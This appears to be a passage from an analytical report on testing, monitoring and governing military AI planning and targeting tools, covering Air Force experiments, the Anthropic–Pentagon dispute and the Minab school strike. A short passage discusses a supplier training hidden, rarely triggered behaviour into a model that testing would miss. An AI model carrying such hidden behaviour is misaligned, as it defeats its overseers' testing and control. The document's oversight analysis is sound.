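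The faults were also hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that had the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The next round tested this problem only weakly, because the simulation could not fully model weather and staff had to announce its effects by hand.

DASH 3 produced the most impressive result. Seven teams took part, with American, Canadian and British operators (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Even if an officer spent ten minutes checking a plan the software had drafted in one minute, the officer and software together would finish eight minutes sooner than the unaided staff.

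Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and given the operators unfamiliar, unclassified data. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing documents so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

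The 97 per cent is also the score of the best tool, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. If seven equally good tools, each right 90 per cent of the time, had drafted 30 plans each, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one scored 97 per cent or better by luck. Being right 90 per cent of the time would still be far better than the human result, but a headquarters that bought the winner expecting 3 per cent of its plans to be faulty would find that about 10 per cent were.

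The Air Force has since connected the tools. In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, software from different companies worked in sequence to identify objects, match weapons to them and draft courses of action. One battle manager said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously taken to do one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Ohlund said analysis of the data was continuing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further round that compared runs with and without the tools, but gives no accuracy figures.

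Errors can accumulate in such a chain. A chain of three tools, each right 97 per cent of the time, is right 91 per cent of the time if their errors are unrelated and nobody corrects them. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time, all 13 would be right 67 per cent of the time.

All these results come from simulations that the Air Force ran and scored itself, and they don't measure civilian harm. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications in the Iran war were correct. The strike on the school in Minab, which was missing from outdated maps, killed 156 people, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the evidence so far does not point to a discrete AI error.

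### Whether haste speeds up adoption

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed testing can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it. Steckler expects trust to determine how widely armed forces use AI, and warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents, and a waiver cannot provide these.

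This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Kane and Chaudhry's main historical example is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which crews trusted the system too much. A lieutenant who began DASH 3 as a sceptic came to trust the tools through use, even though she described some of their output as "about 80% solutions". Users can evidently come to trust imperfect software, at least in an exercise where nobody dies. Too much trust in a faulty system is probably more dangerous than too little, since a system that operators bypass does little direct harm.

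Kane and Chaudhry are more persuasive about the cause of the delays. A new system needs a security authorisation before it can join a government network, which can take 12 to 18 months. No Pentagon decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported getting one in under six months. The authorisation process checks whether software endangers the network, not whether it can recognise a missile launcher. Kane and Chaudhry would therefore grant provisional security approval to fast-changing models but keep a separate capability test that nobody may relax. A programme could save months this way without skipping any accuracy trials.

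Poor planning also causes delays that people blame on testing. The GAO found that programmes often start with unrealistic plans, which tests later expose. It recommends involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles, so that programmes find design faults while they are still cheap to fix.

Another objection to waivers is that they shift the burden of proof. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) argues that the January strategy makes oversight a negotiable exception instead of a baseline requirement. A tester who wants more time must then justify the delay, even though the supplier knows far more about the product.

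### Comparing the expected costs

Let *B* be the benefit of the system per day, *E* the number of extra errors it causes per day compared with the existing process, and *L* the average harm from each error. Fielding the system *D* days early changes the total by

*D* × (*B* − *E* × *L*).

If the three quantities stay constant, the length of the delay affects the size of the result but not whether it is positive. Early fielding is worthwhile if *B* exceeds *E* × *L*.

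Suppose a system saves two lives a day by finding missile launchers sooner, and each extra error kills eight people. One extra error every ten days kills an average of 0.8 people a day, for a net gain of 1.2 lives. Three extra errors every ten days kill an average of 2.4 people a day, more than the system saves. The break-even point is one extra error every four days. Commanders still have a duty to verify each target, even when the system saves more lives than its errors take.

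*B* is easy to overstate. A system that finds launchers saves few lives on a day when no launchers are fired, even if officials approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", as Hegseth told them to. Steckler argues that a force that waits for a major war to adopt AI may have no time to adjust. So peacetime use has some value as practice, though exercises can provide much of that practice. For a new language model, *B* is only the improvement over the tested model it replaces. If that improvement is small, meeting the 30-day aim gains little.

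The larger difficulty is that nobody knows *E* before testing. Suppose the system is either good, saving a net 1.6 lives a day, or bad, losing a net 2. Tests take 90 days and reveal which it is, and the headquarters would use a good system until day 1,000. The table gives the expected number of lives saved.

| Policy | If the chance that it is good is 50% | If the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Field now and never finish testing | −200 | 520 |
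| Test first, then field only a good system | 728 | 1,019 |
| Field now, keep testing, withdraw a bad system | 710 | 1,066 |

Fielding during the tests is better than waiting only if the system has at least a 56 per cent chance of being good. But in both columns, the choice between the last two policies matters far less than whether anyone finishes the tests and acts on the results. A board that waives a test therefore takes a much bigger risk than one that postpones it.

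Field use can improve a system sooner than testing alone. Steckler notes that some American drone makers struggled in Ukraine until they developed and tested their products on the battlefield. Suppose the system that makes three extra errors every ten days has a fault whose repair would cut the rate to one. If finding and fixing the fault takes 30 days in the field but 90 in trials, early fielding leads to 12 more deaths in the first month and prevents 72 in the next two. Early fielding brings this benefit only if users recognise the errors. They will notice a plan that sends an aircraft without enough fuel, but they may never learn that a destroyed building held no weapons.

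Withdrawing a system after its first serious error is a reasonable policy if the error is a wasted drone flight, but useless if the error is irreversible, such as starting a war. Suppose a warning system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing a war that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives a day, five times the benefit in the example. Yet the chance of a disaster within 90 days is under 1 per cent, so early use would almost certainly look like a success.

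Early fielding can make a bad system harder to correct, because a headquarters that adopts the software may reassign the analysts who did the work before. If a bad system stayed in use for another 200 days while the headquarters rebuilt its staff, 400 lives would be lost. With a 30 per cent chance that the system is bad, the expected loss is 120 lives, which outweighs the 47 gained by fielding early. Testing first would then be the better policy even in the right-hand column.

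### Fielding in stages

The safest way for a programme to learn from real conditions is to run the system silently, so that it processes live data but no commander sees its output. In the example of 194 nominations a day, one extra reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each of about 50 randomly chosen nominations a day. After 30 days, the 1,500 checks would be enough to estimate the share of wrong nominations to within about 2.5 percentage points, if the cases were independent. The reviewer would also have to sample objects the system had ignored, to find missed launchers.

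Silent running doesn't show how officers respond to the system's advice, or how an enemy adapts once strikes begin to hit the targets the system nominates. It also denies the unit any benefit from the system, which is a serious loss if the unit is already under missile attack.

Restricting the system to low-stakes tasks provides some of the benefit of early fielding. A new language model could summarise supply reports or suggest drone routes within 30 days of release while its trials for targeting continued. The software's permissions should enforce the restriction, because busy staff may ignore a written instruction. Success at these tasks is weak evidence of how the model would perform at targeting, since a model can summarise fuel reports well and still misjudge an enemy's intentions.

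The third possibility is to approve the system for a fixed period, with a rule for withdrawing it early. The rule might suspend the system if more than 8 of the first 100 nominations checked are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 5 per cent would fail this check about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 15 per cent about 97 per cent of the time. Programmes have to write such rules themselves. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* found that the Pentagon's process for buying software supports frequent releases but gives weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage declining performance.

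An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to continue, but it has little effect if the headquarters can no longer work without the software. The unit therefore has to keep enough analysts to run the old process until the trial ends.

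## Keeping a fielded system trustworthy and investigating its failures

An approval covers one version of a model, working with certain data in certain conditions. Any of these can change once a headquarters starts using the system, often with no sign on the screen. The headquarters needs a way to notice such changes and records that let an investigator work out why something went wrong. Both are harder to get if the supplier keeps the customer from seeing or controlling the software.

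### What makes an approval lapse

A new model version is the most obvious reason that old test results no longer describe the system in use. Smaller edits have the same effect, such as lowering the score required for a nomination from 0.9 to 0.8 or rewriting the standing instructions that a language model receives before each question.

The data can change while the model stays the same, for example if a new camera produces images unlike those in the trials or an agency reorganises a database. A fall in the number of targets also makes a larger share of nominations wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, a false alarm rate of 0.05 per cent was low enough for 95 per cent of nominations to be right. If the enemy withdraws 80 of the 100 launchers, the system makes about 19 true and 5 false nominations a day, so only 79 per cent are right.

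Enemies also adapt on purpose. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged.

Finally, staff may use a system outside its operating envelope without realising it. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental detector trained on missiles seen from one angle. On images from a different angle, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence, so users could not tell from the score that it was failing.

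### How to keep an approval current

Five routines catch most of these changes.

1. Fix the version. The programme stores the approved model with its settings and instructions, and computes a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the files does. The system checks the fingerprint whenever it starts.
2. Keep a retained test set, and run it on every proposed update before the update reaches users.
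3. Monitor the live system by checking a random sample of its output and watching for unusual inputs.
4. Keep a fallback that works without AI, and practise it.
5. Log the inputs, the model version, the output and what people did with it.

The first routine works only if the headquarters holds its own copy of the model. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the headquarters must rely on the supplier to report which version produced an answer.

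A retained test set is most useful for comparing two versions on the same examples. Suppose the old and new versions disagree about 15 objects, and the new one is right about 12. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the new version is probably better overall. Testers should still look at the three new errors. If all three are ambulances marked as launchers, the update may have made the system more dangerous. Testers need to add fresh examples from time to time, as with the independent test set.

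How quickly live monitoring catches a failing system depends on how many nominations analysts check each day. The earlier rule suspends a system if more than 8 of 100 checked nominations are wrong. If new decoys raise the share of wrong nominations from 5 to 15 per cent, the ninth error, which triggers the suspension, will appear after 60 checks on average. If the system makes 100 nominations a day and analysts check 20 of them, that takes three days, during which officers receive about 30 more wrong nominations than usual. If analysts check 60 a day, it takes one day, and officers receive about 10 more than usual.

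Some warning signs appear sooner. If nominations jump from about 100 a day to 150, the cause may be a fault in the system or a real enemy offensive, and nobody can tell which without checking.

Monitoring also has to continue after a strike, when the truth may be easier to establish. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues that the biggest risk depends on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not on whether a human or a machine decides. Without that check, he says, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. In his experience, mistaken strikes often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and an AI that copies existing tasks can produce the same errors faster.

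The manual fallback is probably the easiest routine to neglect. A headquarters that has cut its targeting staff should decide in advance which tasks the remaining people would do by hand, such as air defence warnings and urgent requests from troops under fire. It should also run regular exercises with the software switched off.

### The Army's "black box" memo

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control is a project to put a division's data, communications and planning software on one platform. Anduril leads the team that built the prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies as partners. In September 2025 an internal memo from the office of the Army's chief technology officer called the prototype a black box and rated it "very high risk".

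The memo, which Reuters and other outlets reported the following month, said the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure, problems that had little to do with neural networks. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and no log recorded what they did. A scan of one outside company's application had found 25 serious flaws in the code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

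Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and ranking weaknesses, and the Army said it had since mitigated the critical ones.

The replies are plausible, since an early prototype is partly meant to reveal faults. The remedies are also ordinary: access limited by role and clearance, logs of user activity, and a review of outside code before installation. But an approval based on the September prototype would have been worth little. Even if every model on the platform had been a readable rule, an intruder could have changed the data behind a nomination, and without logs nobody could have shown who did it.

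### Anthropic, the Pentagon and control over a model

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned a different kind of vendor control. The military was using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, partly through the Maven Smart System. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond those already in law. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

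Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons because, its chief executive Dario Amodei argued, current frontier models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The company did not object in the same way to decision support, the use that this dispute put at risk. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a supplier, must decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a company with its own red lines might disable or alter its model during a war. Anthropic told the courts that it could not switch off or change the copies the military was running.

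Pirate Wires links the fight to an update that crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and heightened the administration's fears about who controls the technology. An update can cripple a system without any hostile intent, which is a good reason to lock versions regardless of supplier.

The courts have disagreed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), explains that the Pentagon issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks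 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Much of the argument about control is technical, and inspectors could settle it by finding out who holds the model's parameters, who can install an update, and whether the system still works when they cut every connection to the supplier. They can't easily determine whether the supplier trained something unwanted into the model before delivery. Nobody can read a large neural network well enough to rule that out, and a behaviour that appears in one prompt out of 100,000 would probably escape testing. This is a real drawback of opaque models, and changing suppliers wouldn't remove it, because it applies equally to any company's model that replaces Claude.

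NSPM-11 uses contracts to bar vendors from disabling or materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This supports the first of the five routines but leaves three gaps for a programme to close.

The word "materially" needs a definition. A supplier might regard a small adjustment as routine maintenance even if it raised the false alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, which would double the number of false nominations. A contract could treat any change to the parameters, instructions or filters as material. An official could also approve an update that hasn't been tested, so whoever approves it should see the retained test results first. A rule against disabling a system could delay a supplier that has just discovered a dangerous fault. The contract should oblige the supplier to report such faults within hours, and name an officer who can suspend the system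 at any time of day.

### The school in Minab: what physical evidence establishes

On Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and teachers were sending the children home because the war had begun.

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls painted blue and pink.

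The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the conflict that uses Tomahawks. According to Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, the American military has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and in late June President Trump said he did not think the United States had done it.

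The death toll varies with the source and the date.

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital on the day, as a resident told the Associated Press | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | 150 students |
| Iranian officials quoted in The New York Times, March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156, including 120 students and a six-month fetus |
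| Airwars, record updated in October | At least 157, all identified by name, including 123 children |

The best-supported total is about 156 or 157. The two most detailed counts nearly agree, even though Airwars sought independent sources for each name instead of relying on the prosecutor's list. The prosecutor explicitly replaced the figure of 168, but it still circulates. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) even gives 168 as the number of children alone and adds 14 teachers.

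### What unnamed officials have said about the cause

No published official finding explains why the school was on the target list. The account below comes mostly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. News outlets agree on the outline, but several may have relied on the same officials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

According to people whom investigators had briefed, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed Central Command a record that still listed the building as military, and officers there used it to create the coordinates. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites two sources who also blamed outdated intelligence. One person told the Washington Post (2026) that officials might have mistaken the school for an arms depot in the same area.

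An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread sufficiently among the agencies (Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026)). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, explains why. The analyst recorded the finding in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the record.

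Commanders may also have had a warning immediately before the attack. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is accurate, the strike followed a decision to accept old data as well as a failure to notice it.

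Other safeguards were weak or missing. American doctrine includes an optional procedure, target vetting, that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office and spoke on the record, said staff knew that the no-strike list was out of date. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the office's work on updating it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one and that no such specialist reviewed the site.

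### The disputed role of Maven and Claude

Reports that "AI" chose the school do not distinguish between several roles software could have played. It might have identified the building as a target, moved an existing target up the list, passed the old record to the strike planners, or failed to warn anyone that the record was old.

The evidence is against the first role. Officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology, and that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. A source close to Anthropic also told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists, though that source has an obvious interest in saying so. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the base would have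 been a deliberate target, one that people select in advance and keep on a list compiled over decades.

Claude reportedly generated about 1,000 targets on the first day, which may be compatible with the officials' account if the model selected or ranked entries from the existing list. In that case, it could have helped put the school among the first day's targets without having identified the building, but nothing published shows whether it did.

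The last role has more support. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inaccuracies that people missed. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one. If the staff were relying on the software to check the intelligence while Palantir thought the staff were doing it, nobody was checking. A contract should have specified who was responsible.

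Bloomberg's account seems to conflict with CNN's, in which the platform displayed warnings. Both could be right if the warnings appeared in a government database but never reached the Maven screen. Investigators could check this against the records of what each person saw.

Commentators draw different lessons from this uncertainty. An article in Lawfare blames a deeply flawed target-selection process, whether or not it involved AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to looking only for an isolated machine error, because AI can amplify existing intelligence failures by changing how people exercise judgement. The two views are fairly compatible, since the false entry was apparently a human error and a faster process leaves less time to catch such errors.

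### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. The preliminary inquiry had reportedly established American responsibility by 11 March. By early July, investigators had done much of their work, and Central Command, which commissioned the investigation, was reviewing the results.

Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off ordering the standard in-depth review of the intelligence behind the strike. That review would be the natural place to find out why the 2019 note never reached the database. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly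 complete for months, and in October that the Pentagon would hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November (relayed in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

The delay is unusual. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. During the delay, other headquarters may be using records with the same fault. Brian Hudson points out in his commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

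### What an interpretable model would have changed

If the reported cause is right, an interpretable model would probably have changed little. A readable rule might select buildings listed as part of a naval base unless a school is listed within 500 metres. Given the old record, that rule would have selected the school, and a lawyer who read every line would have found nothing wrong with it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used outdated maps and misidentified it as a Yugoslav arms agency. No machine learning was involved, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

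A readable rule could have helped by showing on the screen that the recommendation depended entirely on one database entry, with no recent image behind it. A careful reviewer might then have asked for a recent image. But that display depends on good records, not on the kind of model.

An opaque model might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti describes computer vision that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes, such as the new walls and the separate entrance. Staff could have sent the site for this kind of review, but it is unclear whether anyone did. An error in such a model would usually waste only a few minutes of an analyst's time, so its opacity would matter little.

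Dated and traceable records would have changed more. If each target entry had shown when someone last verified the building, reviewers could have sorted the list by that date. If the databases had matched entries by location, the 2019 note would have appeared beside the target. A search of public sources would also have helped, since the school had a website and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An enemy could exploit an automatic search by registering false schools at missile sites, so a match should send the target to an analyst rather than remove it from the list.

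Checking the old records against recent images would have taken modest effort. Suppose 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets had old records, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to check each one. The work would take 100 hours, or five hours for a team of 20.

But dates alone might not have been enough. If CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings that the data were old. A stronger design would keep a target off the strike list until a named person had verified it again, and would require a senior officer to sign any exception. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to configure such checks properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a violation. Both arguments are persuasive for a fixed building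 that analysts had years to study, though a legal judgement on any individual depends on what that person knew.

### The logs an investigator needs

Investigators may have little evidence to work with, as an earlier strike shows. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. When journalists later asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that none of the hundreds of American civilian harm assessments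 it had reviewed examined the technology used to choose the target.

For Minab, the most useful log entries would be these.

| Log entry | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and the date someone last verified it | Whether the system could have found the 2019 note |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Which models handled the target, and whether investigators can run them again |
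| The output, including the target's rank | Whether software proposed the school, moved it up the list or only displayed it |
| Every warning, and the screen on which it appeared | Whether reviewers could see that the data were old |
| Who opened, changed, approved or dismissed each item, and when | Who overrode a warning, and how long the review took |

These entries let an investigator distinguish failures that would otherwise look alike. If a commander saw a clear warning and dismissed it, responsibility lies mainly with that commander. If someone had configured the software to hide the warning, the investigator would look at whoever chose that setting and whoever approved it. If there was no warning because the databases were not connected, responsibility lies largely with the agencies that left them separate.

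The log should also record how many warnings each person received. Dismissing the only warning of the day could be reckless. If 900 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, the commander is still responsible for choosing to proceed, but the people who designed the process share more of the blame, because a reviewer can learn very little about any one target from a warning that appears on almost all of them.

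Good logs partly make up for an opaque model. An investigator who can't read the model's reasoning can rerun the same version with the original inputs, then change one of them. Suppose a language model ranked the targets. The investigator could run it 100 times with the original file and 100 times with the analyst's note added. If the school made the first day's list in 95 of the original runs but only 5 of the runs with the note, the missing note probably made the difference. If the school stayed on the list either way, the correction would not have changed the result even if it had arrived. The investigator can't run this test if the supplier has replaced the model and kept no copy.

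Even with 50 megabytes of images and text for each of 1,000 targets, a day's log would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Custody is a harder problem than storage, because the command that ordered a strike has reasons to withhold an embarrassing log. The system should therefore send a sealed copy of each entry to an organisation outside that command as soon as the entry is written, so that investigators don't depend on the people they are investigating.
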